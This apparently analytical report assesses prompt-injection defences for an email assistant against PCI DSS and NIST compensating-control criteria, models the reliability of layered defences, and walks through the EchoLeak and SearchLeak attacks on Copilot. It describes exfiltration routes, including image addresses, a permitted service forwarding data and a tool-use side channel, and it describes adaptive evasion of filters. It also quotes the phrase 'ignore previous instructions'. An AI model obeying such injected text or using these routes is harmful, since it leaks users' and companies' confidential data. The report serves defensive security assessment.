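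This procedure requires much the same reasoning as the card industry's worksheet but sets fewer tests. It has no "above and beyond" rule, for example, so an agency could more easily count something it was already doing as a compensating control. The organisation that wants to run the system also decides for itself whether to accept the control, whereas a firm under PCI DSS has to persuade an assessor.

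NIST lets organisations group controls by the capability they are meant to provide, such as secure remote login, and judge the group as a whole. This suits layered protection better than checking controls one at a time, because the capability may survive even if one control fails. One control's failure may also have caused another's, which separate pass-or-fail checks could easily miss.

### NIST's planned AI overlays

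NIST published its baselines in 2020, before organisations widely deployed assistants built on large language models. It is now developing overlays, which adapt its controls to a particular technology or type of use. An AI overlay would list the controls an organisation should have by default for a system such as an agent. The owner of the email assistant could then identify which of those controls the assistant lacks and compare the substitutes with them.

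The overlay for agents does not exist yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers only predictive AI, with examples such as a model that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. In it, NIST (2026) planned five reports, including one on generative AI and one on agents. Drafts of the first two reports were due by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027. The project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists neither draft.

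That update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Its planned subjects still include ordinary language model assistants, single agents and groups of agents.

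The outline assumes that an organisation using the overlay already has the controls in NIST's moderate baseline, and it explains how to apply some of them to AI. For example, it extends least privilege to the accounts that models and agents use. It also adds controls from outside the baseline, such as measures against the theft of data through the model. One of these calls for checking input for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This check would not protect the assistant from the hidden request in the stranger's email, because a program can recognise a system command by its syntax, but the request is in ordinary English.

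An overlay for agents can require only controls that exist. If it lists filters, limited permissions and monitoring, an owner who has all three will meet the baseline and have nothing to compensate for. This would clarify what the owner is expected to do and make assistants easier to compare, but it would not make the controls any stronger or show that together they protect as well as real prevention would.

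### The payment card criteria applied to the email assistant

PCI DSS would apply to the email assistant only in some cases, for example if a shop used it for an inbox where customers send card numbers. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* states that using AI does not remove any existing requirement. But the standard has no requirement written for agents, as the payments developer Revilla complains in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era*. PCI SSC published *Security Considerations for AI Systems* on 15 September 2026, according to Malone's *Just Published* (2026), but the document's recommendations are only advisory.

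To try the criteria out, suppose that the standard did contain a requirement that no outsider may control what the assistant does. The owner cannot meet it and proposes five compensating measures:

- a model that its developer has trained to resist injection
- a filter that screens incoming mail
- file searches restricted to one folder
- a rule that the assistant can send mail only to addresses the user has written to before
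- logs that trigger an alert when the assistant behaves unusually

The owner has a convincing technical constraint at the level of the model, since no current model reliably ignores instructions in an email. The constraint is weaker for the whole system, because a design with a fixed plan, such as CaMeL, prevents the theft of the price list and still lets the assistant summarise a project. An owner who simply prefers a more flexible design for that task does not qualify for a compensating control. No fixed-plan design is available for the request "Deal with whatever came in overnight", so the constraint is real in that case. An assessor would therefore have to consider the assistant's functions separately.

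The Council's AI guidance makes this criterion harder to meet. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Council advises organisations not to combine sensitive data, outside communication and unrestricted untrusted input in one AI system. The email assistant combines all three. Where a job needs them all, the Council recommends dividing the work among agents with different permissions, so the owner should be able to explain why that would not work.

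The intent of the imagined requirement is clear enough, but rigour is a problem for the trained model and the filter. A rigorous control can still fail sometimes. If a cash card has a random four-digit PIN and locks after three wrong guesses, a thief will get in about three times in 10,000. The bank can calculate that rate, and the thief cannot raise it by guessing more cleverly. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% of injection attempts succeeded, which is about seven times the PIN's failure rate. That figure covers only the attacks in that test, and a more skilled attacker may succeed more often. The rule about recipients is more like the PIN, because no wording in an email can change it.

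The requirement for a similar level of defence is harder to meet for the email assistant than in the patch example. The company with the unpatched flaw keeps attackers away from it by admitting only a few known devices. The email assistant's owner cannot restrict access this way, because anyone may write to the user and the assistant has to read what they send. Monitoring is also weaker. A defender can often look for traffic that exploits a known vulnerability, but Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections did not look harmful. Despite these weaknesses, the owner would have to show that the five measures together protect nearly as well as the missing control, and nobody knows what that control would be.

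Under the "above and beyond" rule, some of the measures that owners most like to cite don't count as extra protection because the standard already requires them. In its *AI Principles*, PCI SSC notes that requirement 7 already limits an AI system's access to what it needs and that requirement 10 already covers logging and monitoring. If the assistant needs only one folder, restricting it to that folder just meets requirement 7. The owner could still combine the folder restriction and the logs with new controls, but the extra protection would have to come from the model's training, the filter and the rule about recipients, and only the rule is deterministic.

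The additional risk is that an outsider who takes control could search the permitted folder, delete messages or write to people in the user's name. The rule about recipients would keep the price list from going to a new address, but it would not protect against a supplier's hijacked account or a stranger to whom the user once sent a refusal. Human approval of each message would reduce this risk, and according to Pogorelec, the Council's guidance calls for it whenever an agent acts on readable card data. The guidance also warns that reviewers who trust AI output too much overlook mistakes. Even an attentive reviewer would miss data hidden in invisible characters.

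The last criterion, that the control must work now and in the future, is hard to meet when developers replace models so often. Within about two months, OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with new models that were less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects. A worksheet that relied on tests of the older model would have been out of date long before the next annual assessment. The maintenance field would at least need a commitment to repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change.

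### Comparing the layers with an objective

A compensating control is judged against the control it replaces, but prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query to compare with. The owner could compare the layers with an imagined perfect equivalent, but the layers would always fall short. The owner could instead compare them with a cruder control that does exist. NIST is considering one for its overlay on predictive AI that restricts input to trusted sources and approved formats. An email assistant that obeyed such a rule would never read a stranger's message, so a stranger could not inject anything. This gives a definite benchmark, but the assistant would lose much of its purpose, and layers that let the stranger's text reach the model would hardly provide comparable protection.

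One could reply that a compensating control should be judged against the security objective, not against any particular control. The card industry's rules give this view considerable support. Appendix B refers readers to a requirement's objective to explain its intent, and organisations use the worksheet to state which objective the compensating control meets, which may differ from the one in the standard. The customised approach drops the prescribed control, and NIST's idea of a capability also focuses on what controls achieve together. If the aim is to prevent outsiders from obtaining the user's files, it should not matter whether a model feature or a set of permissions achieves it.

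The reply works well when the objective is narrow, such as "An outsider cannot make the assistant send a file to an address the user has never written to." The rule about recipients achieves this completely if the software enforces it and the assistant has no other way to send data out. A tester can check both conditions without knowing how often injections succeed or comparing the rule with a hypothetical control.

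Broader objectives are harder to assess. If the objective is that no outsider can control the assistant, the five measures fail because some injections will get through, but almost any set of measures could pass if the objective is only that the risk of outside control should be low. Most of PCI DSS avoids this problem by prescribing a control, so an assessor can judge how much protection is enough by looking at what that control would have provided, as with the patch. Without a prescribed control, the assessor has to decide how many successful attacks a year would be tolerable, which is a decision about which risks to accept.

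So the objective can replace the missing control, but the owner is then arguing directly that the system meets a stated objective, rather than that another control compensates. The card industry expects more of organisations that argue this way. They need the staff and skills to design and test their own control, and they cannot fall back on a compensating control if that control fails. Many firms that use an email assistant would not qualify as risk-mature. It would be more honest for them to claim only the narrow objectives that their deterministic controls achieve, and to record the rest as an accepted risk.

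### Exceptions without an end date

Many compensating controls are meant to be temporary. NIST notes that controls that compensate for a technological limitation may be needed only until the organisation updates its system. In the patch example, the reason for the exception disappears once the vendor releases the update.

However, neither set of rules puts a time limit on compensating controls, and a permanent substitute can be sound. The small firm that audits a sensitive job more often instead of splitting it between employees can keep doing so as long as it stays small. Its size is a real constraint, the original control is well understood, and the audits don't become less effective when criminals read about them.

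With prompt injection, however, the owner cannot say when the constraint will end, the original control is unknown, and attackers can learn to get around the filter. Someone could easily renew such an exception out of habit by copying last year's worksheet and changing the date. The card industry's annual assessment offers some protection because the assessor has to judge the control again each time. A federal agency would have to build a similar review into its own process.

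The review should cover the constraint as well as the control. In 2024, the owner of an email assistant could have written on the worksheet that no known design let the assistant answer requests about a stranger's email while keeping the stranger from choosing its actions. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a design that does this for tasks that suit a fixed plan. An owner who then renewed the old worksheet for those tasks would have been claiming a constraint that no longer existed.

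## How much protection do several layers give?

An owner who lists several compensating measures still has to say how much protection they give together. That depends on what each measure does to an attack, and even more on whether the measures tend to fail at the same time.

### One email on its way through the assistant

In the earlier example, a stranger's email asks for the price list in white text. Seven layers could stand between that email and the theft. The table classifies each layer as probabilistic or deterministic, as Microsoft (2025) does with its own defences.

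| Layer | Kind | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Probabilistic | Likelihood, and detection if it raises an alert |
| Marking of untrusted text | Probabilistic | Likelihood |
| Model training | Probabilistic | Likelihood |
| Tool permissions | Deterministic | Damage |
| Human confirmation | Software enforces the pause, but a person decides | Likelihood that a harmful action goes ahead |
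| Limits on outgoing data | Deterministic | Damage |
| Logging and response | Recording is deterministic, recognising an attack usually is not | Detection, and damage if the response is quick |

The email first passes through a screening classifier. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. The classifier only reports a detection, so the application still has to act on it, for example by blocking the email. A cruder filter could search for white text or for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against lists of bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. The attacker could also drop the white text and put the request in an ordinary sentence in the middle of a newsletter.

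If the screen misses the email, the application can mark it as untrusted before adding it to the prompt. Microsoft's Spotlighting, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, does this in one of three ways: it puts random markers before and after the email, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes the whole text in a standard scheme that the model can decode. In each case, the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Ordinary software adds the marks reliably, but the model follows the developer's instruction only with some probability.

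Training has the same weakness, although it can be very effective against familiar attacks. The assistant's owner usually cannot inspect or adjust this layer.

If the model follows the hidden text and requests a file search, ordinary software can still limit the search to one folder or exclude files with a confidentiality label. Separate guidance from Microsoft recommends granting each privilege only when a task needs it and removing it afterwards. If an injection took effect during a summary, the model would then have no file search to use. Permissions fail when an administrator grants too much, when somebody forgets to label a file, or when the task needs the sensitive data.

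If the model has found the price list and drafted an email, the software can wait for the user's approval before sending it. Copilot in Outlook, for example, writes a draft but leaves the user to send it. Confirmation fails when the user approves out of habit or cannot see what is wrong with the message. It also protects only the steps that the designers recognised as risky. Few designers would require approval before showing the user an answer, although showing an answer can leak data.

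This happens when the answer contains an image stored on an outsider's server. The user's browser requests the image automatically, and the image's address can contain stolen information. Limits on outgoing data therefore have to cover links and images as well as email. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak of this kind, Microsoft blocked the technique and took similar steps against some untrusted links. Microsoft's post also describes a subtler channel. If an outsider can see whether the assistant has used a certain tool, an injection can reveal one bit of information by making the assistant use the tool or not. Limits on outgoing data may not block channels that their designers overlooked.

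Logs may reveal an attack even if every other layer has failed. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) recommend recording which documents the system retrieved, the details of each tool call, the user's approvals and the model version, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. David C suggests also watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early attempts may leave traces. Logging fails if nobody responds to an alert in time.

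### Three layers that each pass one attack in ten

Suppose that three layers each let through 10% of attacks, so that *p* = 0.1. If they fail independently, an attack that has passed the first layer is no more likely than any other to pass the second. The chance of passing all three is

*P* = *p*³ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. On this calculation, three mediocre filters are as good as one excellent filter.

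But layers can fail for the same reason. If the developers of the screening classifier and of the assistant's model used the same public collections of attacks, an attack unlike any of those may get past both. Both may also work better in English than in Welsh. The beta-factor model, which comes from reliability engineering, represents such common-cause failures with a fraction *β*. That share of each layer's failures has a cause that defeats all the layers at once, and the remaining failures are independent:

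*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)³

With *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about 1.07%, more than ten times the figure for independent layers, even though 90% of each layer's failures are independent. Almost all of the risk comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of layers.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*k*. The table gives the results for 100 attempts.

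| Layers, each passing 10% | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.10% | 10% |
| Three, *β* = 10% | 1.07% | 66% |
| Four, *β* = 10% | 1.01% | 64% |
| Three, *β* = 5% | 0.59% | 44% |

A fourth layer with the same weakness adds almost no protection here, while halving the shared failures nearly halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An owner who can make one more improvement may therefore gain more from replacing a filter with something that works differently than from adding another filter.

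The values of *β* are illustrative, and the model is crude. For example, it leaves out causes that defeat two layers but not the third. The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred copies of the same email sent to the same assistant will probably all fail or mostly succeed, so the formula overstates the danger from an attacker who repeats one message. It understates the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure. The number of attempts is likely to grow. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a November 2026 warning from the NCSC that AI is making attackers faster and more persistent while cutting their costs.

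### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

A layer's 10% failure rate describes some collection of attacks, such as the messages in a test. Nobody forces a real attacker to choose from that collection at random. Without the assumption of independence, the chance of passing layers A, B and C is

*P* = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) × *P*(C given A and B).

The second factor is the chance that an attack passes B given that it has passed A. An attacker who keeps whatever worked against A and changes the rest of the message can push the later factors towards 1.

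An attacker who guesses blindly needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past three independent layers that each let through 10% of attempts. The attacker needs far fewer if they can tell which layer stopped each attempt and can adjust a different part of the attack for each layer. For example, they might change the wording to get past the classifier, the pretext to get past the model, and the destination to get past the rule on outgoing data. Finding a version that passes one layer takes ten attempts on average, and the attempts for each layer now add up instead of multiplying, so getting past all three takes about 30.

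Real attacks are rarely so easy to split into parts, because a change that fools the model may alert the classifier. An outsider also gets little feedback from the real assistant, but may be able to practice on a copy. The failed tool calls that David C hopes to detect would then appear in the attacker's logs, not the victim's.

Repeating an attack does not help against a deterministic rule that covers it, so the attacker has to find a gap in the rule or another way out.

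### What containment adds

An extra filter and a tighter permission can look equally good when judged by average loss. Suppose an assistant can read 1,000 confidential files, attackers make 100 attempts a year, and 1% succeed. The owner can expect one breach a year, with up to 1,000 files stolen. An extra filter that stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would reduce this to an average of one breach every ten years. Restricting the assistant to a folder of 100 files would leave one breach a year, but each would expose at most 100 files. Both measures reduce the average loss from up to 1,000 files a year to up to 100.

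The averages diverge once attackers learn to evade the filter. The expected loss then returns to 1,000 files a year, but the folder still contains only 100. Even if every filter failed and all 100 attempts succeeded, the thieves would only steal the same 100 files over and over. Containment limits the loss from a breach even if no one knows how likely the breach is.

Microsoft says it designs its systems so that a successful prompt injection should not harm customers, rather than relying on blocking every injection. It compares this to protections in conventional software that stop attackers from exploiting memory errors programmers missed. CaMeL follows the same principle by denying tools to the model that reads untrusted text.

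The cap applies only to the harm that the permission controls. Restricting access to a folder does not stop a hijacked assistant from deleting mail or writing to a colleague in the user's name, and each new breach can do that kind of harm again. A cap of 100 files also gives little protection if one of them is the price list.

### Measuring the layers of a chatbot

Researchers can test how layers interact by switching them on and off, which is called an ablation. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) did this with a customer-support chatbot in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning that the software searched a collection of 500 documents and added relevant passages to the model's prompt.

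The first layer screened the user's message with a list of known attack patterns and a trained classifier. The second scanned the retrieved passages for suspicious instructions, labelled each part of the prompt by its source and told the model which sources had priority. The third checked the chatbot's answer for signs of a successful attack, such as text that closely resembled the developer's confidential instructions. Some attacks arrived in the user's message and others in a retrieved document.

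Ahmed and colleagues tested every combination of layers on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions. In the table, attack success is the share of attacks that achieved their goal, averaged over the three models, and false alarms are harmless questions that the system blocked or altered. The figures for independent layers are calculated from the single-layer results.

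| Layers in use | Attack success | Expected if layers were independent | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 0.0% |
| Input | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| Context | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Input and context | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Context and output | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

If the three layers worked independently, the share of successful attacks left after all three would be the product of the shares that each layer left. Input screening left 62%, the context layer 73% and the output check 54%, which multiply to 24%. Applied to the original 71.4%, that gives an expected rate of about 17.3%. The measured rate was 11.3%, so the layers worked better together than independent layers would have.

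This is possible because one layer can catch attacks that another misses. The input screen never checks retrieved documents, which carried about a third of the attacks, but the context layer scans them. Together, the input and output layers did slightly worse than they would if their failures were independent. They share a language-processing model, which could make both miss the same attacks, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

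On their own, the layers reduced attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which add up to 79.6. The complete system reduced it by 60.1 points, so Ahmed and colleagues go too far in concluding that the combined effect "exceeds the sum" of the separate contributions. No system could have exceeded that sum, because the attack success rate was only 71.4% to begin with.

The false alarm rates are also odd. The complete system's rate was 4.8%, lower than the input screen's 5.1% alone, although later checks cannot unblock a question that the first layer has rejected. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the context layer stops injections before they reach the output check, but they measured false alarms on harmless questions, which contain no injections. The difference between the two rates is less than one question per model, so it may mean nothing. The gap between 4.8% and the 7.4%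 for the last two layers is harder to attribute to chance. An owner should expect false alarms to increase as layers are added. If the three layers' false alarms were independent, the total would be 12.6%.

Two inconsistencies in the paper are further reasons to treat its numbers cautiously. The paper lists three sources of attacks that add up to 2,240, but its full dataset contains 2,840. It also attributes five of the 32 attacks that beat all three layers to instructions spread over several turns of conversation, even though the test sent each attack as a single message. Of the rest, twelve used wording the input screen did not recognise, eight hid a hint rather than a command in a retrieved document, and seven changed the chatbot's behaviour too little to trigger the output check.

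The attackers in this test did not know about the defences or adapt to them. Even so, at a success rate of 11.3% per attempt, six independent attempts would give an attacker a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. Newer models should do better than the three in the study, but the layers might do worse against someone who had practised on them. All three layers make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't limit the damage from a successful one, as a folder permission does.

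### Four layers around healthcare agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) presents a four-layer design that relies more on containment, for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Agents in healthcare may have access to patient records, and these nine can run commands on their computers and contact outside services, so a successful injection could do far more than falsify an answer.

The first layer is a sandbox, which intercepts an agent's requests to the operating system and blocks the agent from reaching other programs and their files. The second is a separate program that holds the passwords and access keys. When the agent needs an outside service, this program adds the key and forwards the request, so a hijacked agent can use the service but cannot copy the key. The third is a set of network rules that let each agent contact only the sites on its list. The fourth labels untrusted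 text, records who sent each message, and gives the model instructions for handling both.

The sandbox, the key holder and the network rules work the same way whatever the model does. Maiti calls the fourth layer the "most brittle" because it depends on the model following instructions about its own input. If that layer fails, the other three are supposed to limit the consequences.

Even these deterministic layers leave gaps. The list of permitted sites for the company's research and development agents includes GitHub, where programmers store and publish code. Microsoft warns that an agent compromised by prompt injection could leak data by, for example, writing it to a public GitHub repository. A list of sites limits which services receive the company's data, but not which of their users can read it. The company would also have to restrict what its agents may do on GitHub.

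Maiti's results are weak evidence of how well the layers withstand attacks, because they come from an audit of the agents' configuration. On 11 March 2026, the audit found four serious problems, including twelve access keys in one agent's startup file and configuration files that any program on the machine could read. The company fixed all four the same day. Moving the keys into a separate program would prevent this kind of exposure, which is a good argument for the second layer. But the paper gives no attack success rates. It matches the layers to nine of eleven failures that another research team had documented, which shows only that the design addresses them in theory.

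The abstract describes the four layers as deployed, but a later section calls the complete version the "current migration target". In the latest installed version, from 9 March, the agents had a firewall, network logs and a filter on website names, but not yet the sandbox, the separate key holder or the lists of permitted sites. All nine agents did have rules in their instruction files, which belong to the brittle fourth layer. Since a planned control reduces no risk, the strongest parts of the design cannot count towards the company's protection at that time.

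The auditor was itself an agent, with remote access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target in the company's fleet. The company limited the auditor's permissions and kept a log of its actions that it could not alter, but a successful injection could still have given an attacker a route to every other agent. A layer that detects problems can give attackers a new way into the system, so the owner has to count that layer's privileges as part of the risk.

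### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-documented case of several layers failing together in a widely used assistant. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions. An outsider only had to send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it leak confidential information without the employee clicking on anything.

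*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers got past four of Copilot's defences.

| Control | What it was for | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Keeping injections away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Link removal | Deleting links to outside sites from answers | The software did not recognise every way of writing a link |
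| List of permitted image sources | Stopping the browser from contacting unapproved sites | A permitted Microsoft service could pass a request on |
| References to sources | Showing the user which documents Copilot had used | The email asked the reader not to mention it |

The classifier was probabilistic, so its failure is unsurprising. The link removal and the list of image sources were deterministic, but their rules did not match their purpose. The browser refused to load images from sites that were not on the list, but data could still leave the company because a site on the list could forward it. An auditor who checked only that the list existed and was enforced would have found nothing wrong.

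The four controls failed for different reasons, so the beta-factor model does not describe the case well. The case looks more like that of the attacker who needs 30 attempts instead of 1,000. The researchers first found a version that required the victim to click on a link. They then tried to remove the need for a click. When the list of permitted sources blocked them, they searched it until they found a service they could use. Each layer blocked the simplest form of the attack and made some work for the researchers, but none made the gaps in the others harder to find.

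The controls also did not restrict Copilot's access. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and it combined an outsider's email with internal documents in one prompt. According to Ravia, the attack could have exposed anything in that prompt, including earlier conversations and files that Copilot had retrieved. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

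Aim Security reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, and in May Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers that required no action from customers. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10, but Microsoft found no affected customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications.

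Reddy and Gujral conclude that only defence in depth can contain such attacks. EchoLeak is weak evidence for that, since Copilot already had several layers. They also propose that Copilot never use email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, which addresses the cause more directly. EchoLeak would then fail "by design", however the attacker worded the message. They worked from public information and ran no experiments, but this conclusion follows from how the attack worked. However, Copilot would sometimes leave out a customer's email that the employee wanted it to use.

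A second case shows how hard it is to close such gaps permanently. Microsoft's 2025 post says that when a vulnerability is reported, the company also looks for variants of it. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another chain of weaknesses in Copilot, which Microsoft has since fixed. This time the victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot treated text in the link as a request from the user. Microsoft's software made the answer safe only after the browser had begun to display it. Another permitted Microsoft service then passed the data to an outside server, much as in EchoLeak.

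The SearchLeak attack depended on every weakness in its chain, so repairing any one of them would have stopped it. This supports using several layers, provided that at least one of them holds. Separating outside email from internal documents would not have helped, because the hostile text arrived as if the user had typed it. A fixed plan like CaMeL's would have had the same problem, since CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. Varonis recommends cleaning up an answer before the browser displays any part of it, and reviewing every permitted site for services that fetch addresses supplied by someone else.

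## What evidence can show that the layers are enough?

As EchoLeak showed, an auditor who only ticks controls off a list can approve a system that leaks. The owner of the email assistant has to explain why the controls together make a particular claim true, and give evidence for each step. Engineers call such an explanation an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. Safety-critical industries have used such cases for more than fifty years.

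*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) divides an assurance case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is concrete facts, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so the case forms a tree with a single top claim. The most common notation draws claims as rectangles, arguments as parallelograms and evidence as circles. It marks a claim that still lacks full support with a hollow diamond, so an owner can show the gap.

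### A case for the email assistant

Suppose the top claim is "An outsider's email cannot make the assistant send private files out of the company." The terms need definitions first. An outsider is someone who can write to the user but has no account at the company. A private file is any file that the company has not approved for publication. Sending covers every way data can leave the company, including through an image address in the assistant's answer.

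Hidden text may make the model attempt anything, but a file can leave only if some software sends it. If every outgoing channel blocks private files, the claim is true even when every injection succeeds.

| Subclaim | Control | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data can leave only by mail or through a displayed answer | Network rules block all other connections | Deterministic | Configuration, and attempts to connect elsewhere |
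| Displayed answers carry nothing out | Software removes outside links and images before the browser shows any text | Deterministic | Tests or a proof of that software |
| Mail cannot reach an outside address the user has never written to | The mail program checks every recipient | Deterministic | Code review, and tests or a proof |
| Injected text cannot make the assistant mail a private file to an outside contact the user has written to | Model training, screening and the user's approval | Probabilistic | Test results and operating records |
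| The controls stay as they were during testing | Only named administrators can change them | Deterministic, with a procedure | Records of changes |

The case fails for existing contacts. A thief who has hijacked a supplier's account can send the assistant a hidden request and receive the reply. The only evidence against this is a low success rate in tests, which does not show that the attack cannot succeed. Because the top claim depends on every subclaim, strong evidence about the mail program does not make up for this gap.

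The owner could change the design so that ordinary software blocks private material from all outgoing messages, but then the assistant could no longer send a customer the contract they asked for. Or the owner could limit the top claim to addresses the user has never written to, and report the risk from existing contacts separately.

The deterministic branches also have a weak point, because whoever listed the ways data can leave may have missed one. Network rules that block everything by default help, but they would not reveal that a permitted service forwards data to strangers, as one did in EchoLeak. The owner should therefore have someone try to get data out through the permitted services, as well as checking that the blocked ones stay blocked.

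### Benchmarks, red teams, bounties and logs

A fixed benchmark repeats the same attacks on every version of a system. It is cheap to run and quickly shows whether a new version resists those attacks less well. A single successful attack also disproves a claim that the attack is impossible. But a good score is weak evidence that a system can resist real attackers, as Nasr and colleagues demonstrated by breaking twelve defences.

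In adaptive red teaming, testers study the defences and adjust their attacks. If they fail, this shows only that people with their skill, time and information did not get through, so the result means little unless the report states all three. Testers rarely have as much time as the world's attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore recommends giving them extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a system with looser detection thresholds. Testers of the email assistant could receive the screening filter's scores and a test user who approves every message. If they still failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the layers are enough than failure by testers without these advantages.

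A bug bounty pays outsiders for each working attack they report. It attracts a wider range of people than a hired team and can run for as long as the product does. However, a month without reports is hard to interpret, because nobody may have looked, or somebody may have found an attack and sold it elsewhere. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that also buys attacks on black markets if they sell for less than the expected kind of attacker might pay. The price would roughly indicate how difficult it is to find a working attack.

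Of these sources, only operating records show what real attackers do. They can show how many suspicious emails arrive and which tool calls the software refused, but not how many attacks went unnoticed. Before researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, for example, a log with no recorded attacks would have been poor evidence that Copilot was secure.

### What a clean test supports

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts to hijack the assistant, and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

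(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the result supports a claim that the success rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 trials without a success support a bound of about 0.1%. If one of the 3,000 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

Even a 0.1% attack success rate is a weak result for a system that strangers can attack freely. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To support a claim that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of any success, the tester would need about 58,000 trials with no successful attack.

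The trials also have to be independent. For example, the clean test of Claude Code's automatic safety check had 72 scenarios with ten runs each. The upper bound would be about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, but about 4% if repeating a scenario always gave the same result, because there would then be only 72 independent trials. Johann Rehberger's targeted attack later succeeded far more often than either bound.

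The arithmetic was not at fault. The bound applies to future attacks only if they resemble the test attacks as closely as if someone had drawn both at random from the same collection. Suppose that a share *q* of future attacks belongs to a kind missing from the test, and that these succeed at a rate *r*. The overall success rate is then

(1 − *q*)*p* + *qr*.

With *p* = 0.1%, *q* = 5% and *r* = 60%, this comes to about 3.1%, or thirty times the rate that 3,000 clean trials seemed to support. An attacker who knows about the new kind of attack will use only that kind, which pushes *q* towards 1. More trials of the old kinds would lower *p* but leave *q* and *r* unchanged.

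Developers can also spoil a test by training the model on the attacks that succeeded. If the model then passes the same test, the result shows that the training covered those attacks, but it isn't fair evidence about any others. Clymer and colleagues let their hypothetical developer train on the red team's attacks only through the routine patching that will also run after release.

The 3/*n* bound is more reliable for faults that nobody is trying to cause. For example, a random sample of ordinary requests will give a useful estimate of how often the assistant sends a message to the wrong Tom.

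### Safety cases for language model safeguards

The most detailed published work on assurance cases for language model safeguards concerns misuse, in which the user tries to get dangerous help from the model. In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, set out a five-step procedure in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer should first state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, then list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and finally justify in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

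The list should include measures that keep the safeguards effective, as well as measures that block harmful behaviour or keep attackers out. AISI also wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The procedure does not set a pass mark, so two developers could follow all five steps and accept very different levels of risk.

Setting a pass mark requires a way to convert test results into an estimate of risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, said that red teams could measure how hard it was to reach a dangerous capability, but acknowledged that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research. A month later, Clymer and colleagues, some of them from AISI, proposed a method for relating the two.

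Their top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. They consider novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The assistant's safeguards include refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, bans and daily patching. A red team tries to get useful answers to a given set of harmful requests. The main result is how long this takes, because the safeguards are meant to make misuse too slow for most novices to bother.

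Some safeguards would get in the way of the test. If the developer banned each tester who raised suspicion, the red team would spend much of its time opening new accounts. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

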